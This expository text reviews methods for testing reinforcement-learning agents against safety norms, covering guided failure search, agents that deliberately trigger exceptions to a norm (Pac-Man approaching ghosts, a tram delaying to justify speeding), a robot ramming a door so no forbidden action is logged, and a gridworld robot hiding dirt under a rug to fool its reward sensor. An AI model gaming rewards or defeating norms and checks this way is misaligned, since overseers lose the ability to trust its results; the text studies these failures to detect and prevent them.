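The formula requires independent episodes. For each episode, GS and colleagues reset the simulator completely and draw a new starting state and new noise. Three thousand consecutive steps of one run do not count as 3,000 episodes, because the agent may spend all of them in similar situations.

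The limit also applies only to the tested conditions. GS and colleagues add noise to the agent's observations and actions, and calculate a separate limit for each combination of noise levels. A designer who tests many conditions should expect a few of the limits to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all the limits from 100 conditions hold, the designer needs 99.95% confidence in each one. Showing that the violation rate is below 0.1% then takes about 7,600 episodes per condition with no violations.

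An agent can also pass by doing nothing, as Neufeld's Pac-Man did when it never left its starting position. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the agent breaks a safety limit or does not achieve its goal. For a complete ban, the limit is zero uses of f.

A designer who can read the agent's action probabilities can estimate N by adding up the discounted probability of f at every step and averaging the totals over episodes. This works even if the agent never takes f during the test. It helps when the agent has a small chance of taking f everywhere, but not when the agent takes f only in a rare situation that the test never reaches.

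### Searching for the situations that cause violations

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing easily misses rare failures. They trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 3,000 episodes would have had a 97% chance of finding no falls.

They instead looked for starting conditions likely to cause a failure. Agents fail more often early in training, so the researchers used records from that period to train a network that predicts failure from the starting conditions. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the median number of episodes before the first failure, for five agents in each task.

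| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid standing without falling | 110,000 | 33 |

The designer cannot apply the 3/n rule to episodes from a guided search, because they are not typical. Uesato and colleagues can still estimate the true failure rate by giving less weight to conditions that the search chose more often than random sampling would.

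The method assumes that early agents fail in similar ways to the finished one. This is doubtful for a forbidden action, because an untrained agent takes f mostly by accident, while a trained one takes it when that increases its expected return. A designer with a model can choose test cases better by using the one-step test from earlier, which shows at which beliefs the agent would gain most from f. For the robot, those are the beliefs after a failed push, so a good test includes many jammed doors.

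### Making an exception apply

Some agents obey the wording of a norm but defeat its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. Alcaraz is mainly concerned with agents that deliberately bring about an exception to a norm. In one example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but he may eat an orange ghost that is next to him to protect himself. Because eating ghosts earns points, he gains by walking up to orange ghosts.

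Alcaraz says that an exception "defeats" a norm. Under his definition, an agent that then does what the norm forbids is avoiding the norm unless it has an excuse. He lists two:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent cannot reach its goal by a route that complies.
- The agent defeated the norm while following a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

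The definition as worded requires both excuses, but Alcaraz's examples make sense only if one is enough. In the first, a car drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route. He marks this as correct, although only the first excuse applies.

An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if it could have taken another action that would have made the defeat less likely. Alcaraz uses this idea in three methods that rank the agent's objectives. He tested them on six small problems without randomness. In the table, "using an exception" means doing what the norm forbids while an exception applies.

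| Method | What the agent minimises or maximises, in order | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Task reward | 1 |
| Lex | Violations, use of exceptions it caused, task reward | 4 |
| Lex-C | Violations, use of exceptions it caused, goals reached, use of any exception, task reward | 5 |
| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, but ignoring exceptions it caused on a compliant route to a goal | 6 |

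In one problem, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The agent that maximises its reward waits at the stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. With any of the three methods, the tram leaves on time.

In one case, an agent manages a home's energy and may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best share from a common pool. It takes less to help its neighbours, which is one of its goals, and this makes buying legal. Lex-O allows it to buy, but Lex-C doesn't. Alcaraz prefers Lex-O but accepts that others may disagree.

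The six problems contain only a few states each, and Alcaraz judges the results by his own definition. The results show that Lex-O does what he intends, but they don't show whether it works in larger or random environments. The methods also need signals during training that show when a norm is defeated, and Lex-C and Lex-O need information about when the agent reaches a goal. None of the methods covers agents that defeat norms for each other.

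Without using any of these methods, a designer can look for this behaviour by deleting the exception and then solving the POMDP or training the agent again. If the tram is late much more often when lateness permits speeding, the agent is probably causing the delays.

A ban on f in every state has no exceptions, so the agent cannot avoid it in this way. The agent may still be able to reach the same result through another action.

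### Reaching the same result through another action

The robot in the earlier example breaks the door by ramming it with a trolley, yet the log contains no use of "force" and every check in this section succeeds.

Nickles and Rettinger's logic can cover such substitutes. If the marker V holds in every state with a newly broken door, the logic forbids ramming the door as well as forcing it. Their reward rule, however, penalises only the action the designer names.

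The designer therefore also needs to measure the result that the norm is supposed to prevent. For a finite-state controller, the designer can do this by replacing u_i in the equations for N with the probability that the action breaks a door in that state. In test runs, the designer counts broken doors as well as uses of f. The count of broken doors depends on how carefully the doors are inspected, whereas a log records every use of f. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that finding no side effects in a medical trial means little if nobody looked carefully for them.

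Osei (2026) built a small test of this kind in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four units of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt and vacuuming it up each earn 1 point. Emptying the vacuum into the bin earns nothing, although that is the real objective.

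Osei trained one agent on the sensor's reward and another on the same reward with a penalty of 2 for each unit of dirt it covered. The second agent also lost 2 points if it was still carrying dirt when the 40-step episode ended. Without that second penalty, it could have vacuumed up dirt and kept it instead of covering it.

| Result of the final test episode | Sensor reward only | With penalties |
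|---|---|---|
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Units still in the vacuum at the end | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from Osei's proof that, in this grid, the rise in the sensor's count equals the number of units delivered, plus those covered, plus any still in the vacuum. For the second agent, the count rose by 3 with two deliveries and no covering, so one unit was still in the vacuum. Osei nevertheless describes this agent as free of abandonment. The agent may have run out of time, since it had not learned to move efficiently.

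The results for the first agent are also slightly inconsistent. Osei reports a final sensor count of 23 for both agents, but the grid starts with a count of 20, so the first agent should have ended with 22 after covering two units.

The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's. Osei also used a single layout for all training and testing.

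Removing the cover action would have made covering impossible, and in this grid it would also have stopped most of the cheating. The robot can hold only one unit, so it has to empty the vacuum before it can earn another point. By Osei's identity, the number of deliveries would then be at most 1 less than the rise in the sensor's count. With a larger vacuum, removing the action would not be enough, because a robot with room for all four units could keep them all and earn the full sensor reward without delivering any.
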